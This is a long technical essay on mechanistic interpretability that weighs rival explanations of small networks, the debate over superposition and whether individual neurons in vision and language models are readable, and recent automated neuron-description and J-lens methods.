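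The paper reports a similar result for an untrained version of BERT. A simple classifier could use the model's activations to predict, better than chance, whether a film review was positive, because random weights still pass on information about the words. Earlier research had found that sparse autoencoders applied to untrained transformers produce features that look interpretable.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The questions can include what happens after an ablation or a swap. The error of an explanation e is then

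L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. If one explanation has the lowest error, it is identifiable. If several tie, the researchers should report all of them. In practice they can ask only a limited number of questions, so they should also report how uncertain the ranking is.

Asking fewer questions can't make a perfect explanation more identifiable. Any explanation that is correct on every question stays correct when some are dropped, and other explanations may then be correct on all the remaining ones too. Adding questions can rule explanations out, as the swap did in the exclusive-or network.

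The paper also recommends applying the same method to randomised versions of the network. Twenty are enough for a conventional significance test, since a result that beats all twenty has a p-value of 1/21, just under 5%. This would expose findings that don't depend on training, but the paper calls it a low bar. Two rival explanations could both fit the trained network much better than they fit any randomised one.

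### Three accounts of multiplying permutations

Between 2023 and 2024, three teams gave different explanations of networks with the same design, trained on the same task of multiplying permutations. A permutation of five objects is one of the 120 ways to rearrange them. Multiplying two permutations means applying one after the other, and the order matters. The network receives permutations a and b and gives a logit to each possible answer c. The right answer, written ab, is the result of applying b and then a.

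Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the networks use matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

Such an assignment is called a representation. In this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), and its neurons multiply them. The output weights then calculate the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹ for each possible answer c. The trace is largest for the right answer, where ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹ is the identity matrix. The modular addition algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

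In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One uses four-by-four matrices, and the other assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Replacing the logits with the values predicted from these two representations cut the loss by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from the simple case of +1 and −1. They concluded that the neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1.

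A neuron can test whether the product ab belongs to this coset. Permutation b moves the object in place 5 to some place j, and permutation a moves the object in some place k to place 1. The product moves it from place 5 to place 1 only if j and k are the same. The neuron receives one number that depends on j and another that depends on k:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from b, if j is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
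| Number from a, if k is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers add up to 0 only when j and k match, so an active neuron means that the product does not move the object from place 5 to place 1. An inactive neuron doesn't prove that the product makes this move, because ReLU also turns negative sums into 0, but a second neuron with the signs reversed is active in those cases. Testing all 25 pairs of places this way identifies any permutation.

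Stander and colleagues found this kind of grouping in over 99% of the neurons in 228 networks, and in most of them it was almost exact. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps negative sums by making them positive. The networks still got every answer right, and their loss fell from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion. The coset account explains this improvement, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

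The logits could not show which account was right, because both accounts predict very similar logits. For the four-by-four matrices, the trace is the number of places where c and the right answer agree, minus 1. In the coset account, the network counts the cosets that c and the right answer share, and in the simplest case they share one for each place where they agree.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found both accounts incomplete. The matrix account does not explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. The coset account requires the two numbers to cancel when the places match, but it doesn't specify their values otherwise, or how strongly each neuron should affect each logit. Many sets of weights fit that description, and some would give wrong answers.

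In their own account, the four-by-four matrices shuffle a set of five evenly spaced vectors, just as the permutations shuffle five objects. A group of neurons has 25 members, one for every ordered pair of these vectors, all using the same five numbers. When the neuron in the example is active, it lowers the logit of every answer that would move the object from place 5 to place 1, and slightly raises the others. An active neuron lowers the logits only of answers that its inputs have ruled out, so it never lowers the right answer's logit. For each wrong answer, at least one active neuron lowers the logit.

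The first two teams were therefore both partly right, but neither explained how the neurons fit together. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have the structure they describe if and only if both earlier descriptions hold. Their account also explains why networks learn this representation more often than another with matrices of the same size. The other representation shuffles at least ten vectors, so a full group needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

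The team compared the accounts by turning them into proofs of the network's accuracy, using the method of Gross and colleagues. In an ideal network of the kind the accounts describe, the logits depend only on how c differs from the right answer, so checking one pair of inputs covers all 14,400 pairs. The rest of the proof bounds how far the real network can differ from the ideal one.

They tried this on 100 networks. Proofs based on cosets guaranteed an accuracy of 0% every time. Proofs based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks, and took about a third as long as running every input. For roughly half of the networks, these proofs guaranteed nothing. Many of those networks did not fit the account, for example because some of the 25 pairs had no neuron. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks, although all 100 have the properties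 that the first two teams described.

A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account, since the proof may have made overly pessimistic assumptions about whatever the account leaves open. But the interventions that Stander and colleagues used to support the account are weak evidence for it. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the coset account could not describe correctly, the results still seemed to support the account.

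### Several groups of neurons in one language model

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can check every subset of a few neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this with two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The model has to get from the tower to France, then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer is the intermediate step, France in this example.

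This made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the right one in 28 of 32 cases across three small models. Random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that between one and eight neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference.

Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model favored the right answer by a small margin, but in 4 of the 13 where the margin was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large margins after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. It is plausible because a small margin is easier to reverse.

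In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect, and the result held for reworded and new questions. The preference depended on these neurons being active, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city. Replacing their activations with those from a different capital question changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question.

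Larger circuits can vary in the same way. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with few connections in common can reproduce the same behaviour. A large model has so many possible circuits that some very different sets of connections add up to nearly the same output. These small differences do not change the model's answer as long as that answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives.

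Different circuits may be versions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. The circuits differed even between repeated searches on the same kind of text. But connections found only with rare words, for example, also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

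*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) is less reassuring. It varied seven defensible choices that researchers make when they search for a circuit, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore need to test in each case whether one circuit can replace another.

### When do two explanations conflict?

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and method but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different neurons. Under a narrower definition, two explanations are incompatible only if they predict different results for the same input or the same change to the network.

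By the narrower definition, many pairs of explanations differ only in wording or detail. Swapping the labels "on" and "off" throughout an explanation changes none of its predictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives two similar cases, in which researchers describe the same activations with different coordinates or add a variable that doesn't affect the output. One explanation can also be a less detailed version of another. "This neuron counts the inputs that are on" implies "this neuron is active if any input is on", so both can be true.

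Two explanations that name separate groups of neurons, each able to change an answer, don't conflict either, unless one claims that its group is the only one that can. "At least one neuron is active" and "exactly one neuron is active" do conflict, because they predict different outputs when both neurons are active. Clock and Pizza would also conflict as explanations of one network, since only Pizza predicts weak pairs.

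Preferring the shortest explanation rules out some candidates, such as circuits with idle connections. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. The shortest explanation can also be wrong. When two neurons are redundant, it includes only one of them, even though there is no reason to choose one over the other.

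Combining different kinds of evidence works better. Ablating redundant neurons separately and then together shows that both matter. Swapping activations between questions exposed the neurons that seemed to store capitals, and testing on new names exposed the maps that worked like lookup tables. In the permutation networks, trying to prove accuracy revealed gaps that interventions had missed. But two different algorithms can both score highly on swaps, so researchers have to test rival algorithms as well.

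Some researchers would accept several explanations as long as each is useful for predicting or controlling the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe motion in different terms but make identical predictions. A network could likewise have two complete explanations if each lets us derive its outputs on all inputs in the stated range. The comparison does not hold if researchers have checked the explanations on only part of that range, because two explanations that agree on every tested input can still disagree on an untested one.

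## Why were single neurons thought unreadable, and was that right?

Explaining a network at the neuron level requires knowing what each neuron represents. Early studies of deep networks found many neurons that matched recognisable concepts. But *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traces reports of neurons with several unrelated meanings back to 2016. By 2023, much of the field had given up on neurons as the units to explain.

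### The case against neurons

The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. When Olah and colleagues used a computer to adjust an image to activate this neuron, the result contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle feature that cats and cars share.

A second problem is that someone who studies InceptionV1's dog neurons one at a time will find dogs and miss the car feature that the network seemed to spread over them.

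Even when a neuron looks readable, its explanation can change with the dataset, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. The usual way to label a neuron is to collect the texts that activate it most. If a neuron responds to both chess openings and legal deadlines, someone who searches court rulings will label it "deadlines", someone who searches chess magazines will label it "openings", and each label will fit the texts that person searched.

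Two projects in 2023 measured how interpretable single neurons are. At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron in a GPT-2 model, then predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations accounted for more than half of the variance in only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. At Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the neurons' activations and studied its features instead.

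Those scores come from old or tiny models, and they depend on the standard used. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises an experiment in which people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of a language model's MLP neurons, which is a much easier test than predicting half the variance. Changing the neurons' activation function raised the share to 60% without hurting performance, although it may also have made some of the remaining features harder to find. The increase was early evidence that a network's design affects how readable its neurons are.

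### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition was one explanation for this. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that it occurs in small networks. They trained the networks on artificial features, so they knew exactly what the features were.

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild the original:

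x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a list of constants. Training reduces the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of the directions for features i and j, so it measures how much feature j adds to the output for feature i. The entries for different features are all zero if the directions are at right angles, but when there are more features than dimensions, some directions have to overlap.

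Elhage and colleagues tried this with five features and two dimensions. When the features were common, the network used one dimension for each of the two most important features and did not represent the other three. When the features were rare and equally important, it represented all five, with their directions 72° apart, like the corners of a pentagon.

The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. If feature 1 points along (1, 0), feature 2 points along (cos 72°, sin 72°), or (0.31, 0.95). Their overlap is 1 × 0.31 + 0 × 0.95 = 0.31. Feature 3 is 144° from feature 1, so their overlap is cos 144°, or −0.81. The table shows what happens when features are fully on and every constant in b is −0.31.

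| Feature | Direction | Sum, only 1 on | Output | Sum, 1 and 3 on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

The sums are the values before the network adds the constant and applies ReLU. When only feature 1 is on, ReLU removes the negative overlaps and the constant removes the small positive ones. Feature 1 remains, but its value is too low, so the trained networks compensate with slightly longer directions. When features 1 and 3 are both on, the output wrongly shows only feature 2, which is off.

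Superposition therefore helps only if features rarely occur together. In the pentagon experiment, each feature was on 5% of the time. At that rate, exactly one feature is on in about 20% of inputs, and two or more are on in about 2%. If each feature were on half the time, two or more would be on in 81% of inputs. The ReLU is essential too. Without it, the negative overlaps would count as errors, and storing more features than there are dimensions would never help.

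### Why a neuron's meaning would depend on context

Suppose the two compressed numbers are the activations of two neurons, and the first is 0.31. Feature 2 or feature 5 could be fully on, or feature 1 could be weakly on. Telling these cases apart requires the second neuron's activation, which is 0.95 if feature 2 is on, −0.95 if feature 5 is on and 0 if feature 1 is on. Ablating the first neuron would also disturb all five features, so the result would be hard to interpret.

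The two numbers are not quite neurons, because no nonlinear function acts on them. Rotating all five directions together would change both numbers without changing the output. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained other networks that also had a ReLU on the compressed layer. In these networks, features tended to line up with neurons. Common features each got their own neuron, and as features became rarer, more neurons represented several features. Some networks contained both kinds of neuron.

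Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, so 40 neurons can compute only 20 of them exactly. When the features were rare enough, the networks used superposition to handle more features than they had neurons. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Their strongest activations appeared to come from a single feature, but their weaker ones came from a mixture. Researchers had seen the same pattern in language models, but Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of their results would carry over to real networks.

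Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. If a two-neuron layer represents two features along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though there is a dimension for each. Rotating the activations would separate the features perfectly.

### Was the evidence misread?

Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In* with Olah, no longer accepts its evidence for superposition. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, offers the working hypothesis that InceptionV1's neurons were unreadable because of weak tools and flaws in the network's architecture.

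Olah and Cammarata, who found the car circuit in 2019, thought that later neurons read the car feature back out of the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, so there is no reason to think that the network was storing the car feature there. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article by 高 (2026) from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, reports that Cammarata thinks the "dog" neurons respond to things that face the camera and have two matching sides. A car seen from the front fits this description, so the car signal passes through these neurons on its way to the circuits that classify cars and dogs. InceptionV1's training images include far more dogs than cars. Adjusting an image to activate one of these neurons as much as possible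 tends to produce a dog.

Cammarata similarly explains the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. According to 高, the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and V-shaped sprays from fireboats activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels lower its activation. The older method of generating images added whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's function. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and looked at what suppresses it as well as what excites it.

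This contradicts what Olah and colleagues concluded in 2020, and the tests they used on curve detectors could help decide who is right. A plain drawing of a V, without fur or metal, should activate the neuron, and the activation should fall as the V opens into a curve. The explanation also has to account for the cat legs, which are not obviously V-shaped.

The retrained networks are stronger evidence. Cammarata trained new versions of InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, which other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn, but kept the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99–100% were. If a shortage of neurons had forced the original to mix unrelated things, a network of the same size should have had the same problem.

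Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind, but they did not combine unrelated things. In the most extreme test described, Cammarata cut the layer with the curve detectors from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten neurons were readable, and a single neuron for curves and rings had replaced the ten curve detectors.

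That result is less of a problem for superposition than it seems. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks also merge features under some conditions. When two features a and b usually occur together and there is room for only one, the network stores their combination, (a + b)/√2, and drops the difference between them. As features become rarer, the networks use superposition instead. Curves of different orientations are common in photographs and often appear together, so the toy models suggest that a network would merge them. Language models have to deal with much rarer features. Elhage and colleagues note, for example, that a language model may know who they are even though their names probably make up far less than a millionth of its training text.

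### Recursive generalization

Some neurons in current networks still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata explains most of them by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning during training, extends to related meanings, and then extends from those to others. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but the first and last meanings look unrelated because "do it yourself" does not contain "iy".

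高 gives an example from vision. A neuron for rapeseed flowers might spread to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually respond to broccoli. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least readable neurons as they developed. These neurons also seemed to be spreading to related things, but going too far.

One risk with this idea is that people can find a link between almost any two things. If the neuron had responded to rapeseed and taxis, someone could have linked them by the color yellow, or rapeseed and honey by bees. A link is convincing only if the neuron's responses developed along it during training, which researchers can check by saving copies of the network as it trains. If the idea is right, the "iy" neuron should respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself". Researchers could also ask people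 to judge how closely pairs of meanings are related, without telling them which pairs come from a single neuron and which come from different neurons.

Even if a neuron came to respond to several things for a sensible reason, it can be awkward to use in an explanation. If it is active for both rapeseed and broccoli, a later neuron that depends on it can only tell them apart using other inputs, so the weight between the two neurons has more than one meaning. Cammarata thinks why things share a neuron matters more than whether they do. That is reasonable if the question is whether a neuron can be described at all, but an explanation of a particular prediction also has to identify which of those things the neuron was responding to.

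Cammarata extends the hypothesis to language models. A preliminary audit of one model found that about 90% of neuron poles had a single main job, where a neuron's pole is either its positive activations or its negative ones.

### The interference argument

Neurons could also be readable if superposition occurs only elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a well-trained language model near its full capacity to compress features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons.

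The residual stream needs compression more than the neurons do, because every layer adds its results to it and it is usually narrower than a single layer of neurons. In the tiny language model described earlier, it is only a quarter as wide.

Compression is also cheaper there, because storing a feature produces less noise than computing with it. Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq worked out the difference in *Circuits in Superposition 2*. They imagined a network with D neurons in each layer that has to run T small circuits, each d neurons wide, with at most z of them active at once. If Td is greater than D, the circuits have to share neurons. An active circuit then sends stray signals into inactive circuits that use some of the same neurons. In the next layer, the stray signals can return to the active circuits as noise. A circuit's weights remain in the network even when the circuit is inactive,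 so the noise depends on the total number of circuits as well as on how many are active. Compared with the signal, the typical error is about

√(zTd²/D²)

A network with 4,000 neurons in each layer has room for 400 circuits that are each 10 neurons wide, if the circuits share no neurons. If they share neurons and 10 circuits are active at a time, the formula gives noise of about 0.32, or about a third of the signal, for 1,600 circuits. For 16,000 circuits, the noise is as large as the signal. These figures ignore constant factors, but they show how quickly noise becomes a problem as circuits are added.

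Linsefors and Bushnaq found that, when worst cases are also allowed for, the number of circuits a network can run grows with the square of its width. The number of features it can store grows exponentially with width. Doubling the width therefore allows about four times as many circuits but roughly squares the number of features the network can store.

The noise that returns to active circuits first appears in the second layer. It does not arise in toy models with only one layer of neurons, including the absolute-value networks, so these models may make superposition look easier than it is. But the calculation does not rule out sharing neurons, since even 1,600 circuits would be four times as many as fit without sharing. Linsefors also judges that, for a network, the drawbacks of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gains. As further evidence, Linsefors cites *Interpreting Language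 Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, in which a method of splitting up a model's weights found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

Other theoretical work suggests a greater benefit from sharing neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* describes a single MLP layer that checks, for every pair of m features, whether both are on. The number of neurons it needs grows only as m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. With eight times as many features, the layer checks about 64 times as many pairs with only about four times as many neurons. The input features can themselves be in superposition. This result assumes ideal weights, which training may not find.

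Small trained networks have given mixed evidence of computing in superposition. One appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, which would be a clear case. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the network's advantage to a flaw in the set-up, where a noisy residual stream mixed the inputs. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing. *Computation in Superposition* examined a network that had learned to recognise valid pairs of first and last names. The network did this partly by superposition and partly through neurons that used another method.

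A fact does not need a neuron of its own, which answers the obvious objection to Linsefors that language models know more facts than they have neurons. Twenty neurons that each stand for a readable yes-or-no property have about a million possible combinations, and a combination can single out a fact just as rules about ranges and last digits can together single out 158. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out weights, without any training, that let an MLP layer store about as many facts as its number of parameters allows. So a layer can hold more facts than it has neurons, but this is little evidence of whether the neurons in a trained layer are readable.

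### Evidence that would separate the views

Turner and colleagues still hold the older view that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each contributes to several features depending on the context. They agree with Linsefors about the residual stream, and if that shared view is right, a model could have readable neurons and still have the interference weights that make the tiny language model hard to read.

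Comparing separately trained networks may not show whether neurons group things arbitrarily. Random groupings would differ from one network to the next, but Elhage and colleagues found that superposition also follows patterns in the data, such as which features tend to occur together, so two networks might group the same unrelated things.

A better test is whether later neurons recover a feature from a combination of earlier neurons, none of which represents it alone. The car circuit was supposed to be an example. Researchers could look for such combinations in many networks and ablate each one while changing the individual neurons as little as possible. It would support superposition if the later neurons then lost the feature, and Cammarata's view if a thorough search found no such combinations.

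Researchers could test Linsefors's argument by giving toy models far more rare, unrelated features than neurons and varying the number of layers. If noise between layers prevents features from sharing neurons, they should share neurons freely in a one-layer network and less in deeper ones. Cammarata's view implies that even the one-layer network should avoid arbitrary groupings of features, which is hard to reconcile with the toy models that Elhage and colleagues have already trained.

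Elhage and colleagues also predicted that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons on each token, would have less superposition because they can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. Cammarata found mixture-of-experts and dense language models about equally readable. This is mild evidence against superposition in the neurons, unless the audit was not sensitive enough to detect it.

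Sensitivity is a concern because a neuron's strongest activations can appear to have a single meaning under either view. In the absolute-value networks, the mixture appeared in the weaker activations. A fair test must therefore include weak activations and use ablation to find which ones affect the output. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with a single meaning depends on how many of the weaker activations are included, but reports that including more of them mostly adds related meanings. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, also responds weakly to steam engines and to stories about other voyages.

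## Can the neurons of current language models be read?

Researchers now mostly use language models to read neurons. In 2024, Choi and colleagues built a system that wrote a short description of each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They also described some of the neurons by hand. On their own quality measure, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The system made it practical to label a whole model, but scoring higher than people did not show that its labels were good, since people may also be poor at describing neurons.

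Cammarata's preliminary audit covered Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. About 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. At that rate, a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, would have 40,000 to 80,000 poles that are not yet understood.

Cammarata doesn't treat these percentages as precise. They depend on the cutoff for weak activations, how deep in the model the neuron is, and what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that responds to closely related idioms in two languages could be counted as having one job or two. Cammarata included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

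The audit tool also made mistakes. It classified each activation using only the text before it, so it missed that the *Titanic* neuron is often active when the next word is "boat", and it listed those activations as unrelated jobs. Cammarata says that apparently unrelated jobs almost always turn out to be related on closer inspection. That may be true, but re-examining only the neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs will correct errors in only one direction. A fair audit would also re-examine the neurons that seem to have none, since the tool may also have missed unrelated jobs.

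### Removing the weak activations

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, published more systematic tests. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

They first tested how many of the active neurons matter. For each token, the chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 3,776, or 92.2%, to zero. Doing this in every layer raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

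Removing all the weak activations together is a fairly demanding test. If the researchers had removed them one at a time, each might have seemed unimportant only because others compensated for its loss. The result suggests that a small part of these neurons accounts for most of what they contribute to a prediction.

Whether 2.9% is a small loss is less clear. To judge it, we can convert it into lost training compute, as Bushnaq recommends in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024). Suppose again that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. The fraction of the original compute that would give a loss 2.9% higher is then

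1.029^(−1/0.05) = 1.029^(−20) ≈ 0.56

By this estimate, the pruned model performs like one trained with 56% of the original compute. The result depends heavily on the exponent, which is assumed rather than measured for this model. An exponent of −0.1 would give 75%, and −0.03 would give 39%. Even 39% is far better than the tenth or less that Bushnaq estimated for most sparse autoencoders, though the comparison is rough because the models and scaling curves differ.

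The average loss also doesn't show which tokens the model predicts worse. If the original loss is 2.0, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058. If that rise were spread evenly, the probability of each correct token would fall by about 6%. If it all came from one token in fifty, the probability of each of those tokens would be about 18 times lower. A long calculation could go wrong at one such token even though the average loss rose by only 2.9%.

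The test also did not alter the attention heads or the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token. The 92.2% therefore refers only to neurons in the experts that the router chose.

### Giving a neuron several jobs

An important neuron can still be hard to describe. Tigges and colleagues looked at which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped the cases into "modes", each with its own computational function. Two texts on different subjects can therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron performs the same function in both.

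Most neurons had either one mode or one that was far more important than the others, and the rest had a few. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but argue that a short description can cover a neuron's important activations.

This is a reasonable way to deal with neurons that look polysemantic, but it makes explanations of predictions longer. Someone who sees the Colorado neuron in a circuit also has to find out which mode it was in. The connections that define the modes can help, because an activation from weather-related neurons probably has a different role from one caused by the names of American states.

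The descriptions fit best at the extremes of a neuron's range, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, where neurons have most of their influence. The other 94% of activations are mostly weak. The pruning test suggests that weak activations have little effect on average, but someone explaining a particular prediction would still have to check that it was not an exception.

### Can the descriptions predict anything?

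AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions. Tigges and colleagues then tested what another model could do with a description alone.

In the detection test, a judge model read a description of a neuron and predicted whether it would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the passages in which the neuron didn't fire were random text. Guessing would be right half the time if the two kinds of passage were equally common.

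Random text is easy to rule out, though. A judge who thought the Colorado neuron detected any western American state would rarely make a mistake, because few random passages mention one. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would better test whether the description is precise.

If a neuron rarely fires, 95% accuracy on a balanced test is also little evidence that its description would work well on ordinary text. Suppose the neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both about passages that activate it and about passages that don't. Of 100,000 passages, 100 activate the neuron and the judge finds 95 of them. But it also picks out 4,995 that don't, so fewer than 2% of its positive predictions are correct. In practice, the judge's error rates may differ between the two kinds of passage.

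The simulation test is harder. The judge has to estimate the neuron's activation at every token, and the researchers put those estimates into the model in place of the real values. They compare the result with what happens when they ablate the neuron. In terms of loss, the score is

damage recovered = (L(ablated) − L(simulated)) / (L(ablated) − L(ceiling))

where L(ceiling) is the lowest loss that a simulation could have reached under the conditions of the test. The descriptions recovered 73% of this restorable damage.

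The ceiling affects how we should read that figure. Suppose the model's normal loss on some passages is 2.00, and ablating the neuron raises it to 2.20. If the best possible simulation would bring the loss down to 2.04, a simulation can undo at most 0.16 of the 0.20 increase. One that reaches 2.083 undoes 0.117, which is about 73% of that maximum but only about 59% of the full increase. The test also covered only strong activations, so it does not show how well the descriptions capture weaker ones.

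Still, this is much better evidence than a plausible label, because the estimates have to be accurate enough for the rest of the network to use. A description that only named the right topic would often give the wrong values from one token to the next. It is unclear what would happen if someone simulated thousands of neurons at once. Errors in each neuron would affect the others, and errors that are harmless in one neuron could add up.

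Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is a good check that a description has found something that activates the neuron, but it can't show that the description is complete. An agent could write a passage about Colorado that strongly activates a neuron without discovering that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

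### Reading what a neuron writes

These descriptions all start from what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked instead at what neurons add to the output.

One of their examples is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active both when the model answers a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have almost nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". The description from Choi and colleagues' system doesn't mention "John".

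Whenever the neuron's gate is open, its activation is negative, so it subtracts its down vector from the residual stream. That vector points away from "John", so subtracting it makes "John" more likely. Someone who read the down vector without checking the activation's sign would get the neuron's effect backwards.

A neuron's output is easier to describe than its input. Many different texts can activate a neuron, but it always writes a multiple of the same vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is one that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. The network itself adds a neuron's vector, and when and how strongly it does so depends on the context.

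To read these vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic had introduced earlier in 2026. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the measurement as a nudge to the residual stream at one layer, followed by a look at how the final layer moves. Averaging the responses over many positions and prompts gives a matrix J for that layer. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix U then shows which tokens the nudge makes more or less likely. For a neuron with down vector w and activation a, the reading is

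change in logits ≈ a · U J w

In a residual stream with two dimensions, a neuron might have a down vector of (1, 0.5), which a matrix J turns into (1.1, 1.0) by the final layer. If the unembedding vector for "John" is (−1, −1), its dot product with the transformed vector is −2.1, so an activation of −3 raises the logit of "John" by 6.3. Without J, the result would be 4.5, because the calculation would leave out how later layers change the neuron's effect.

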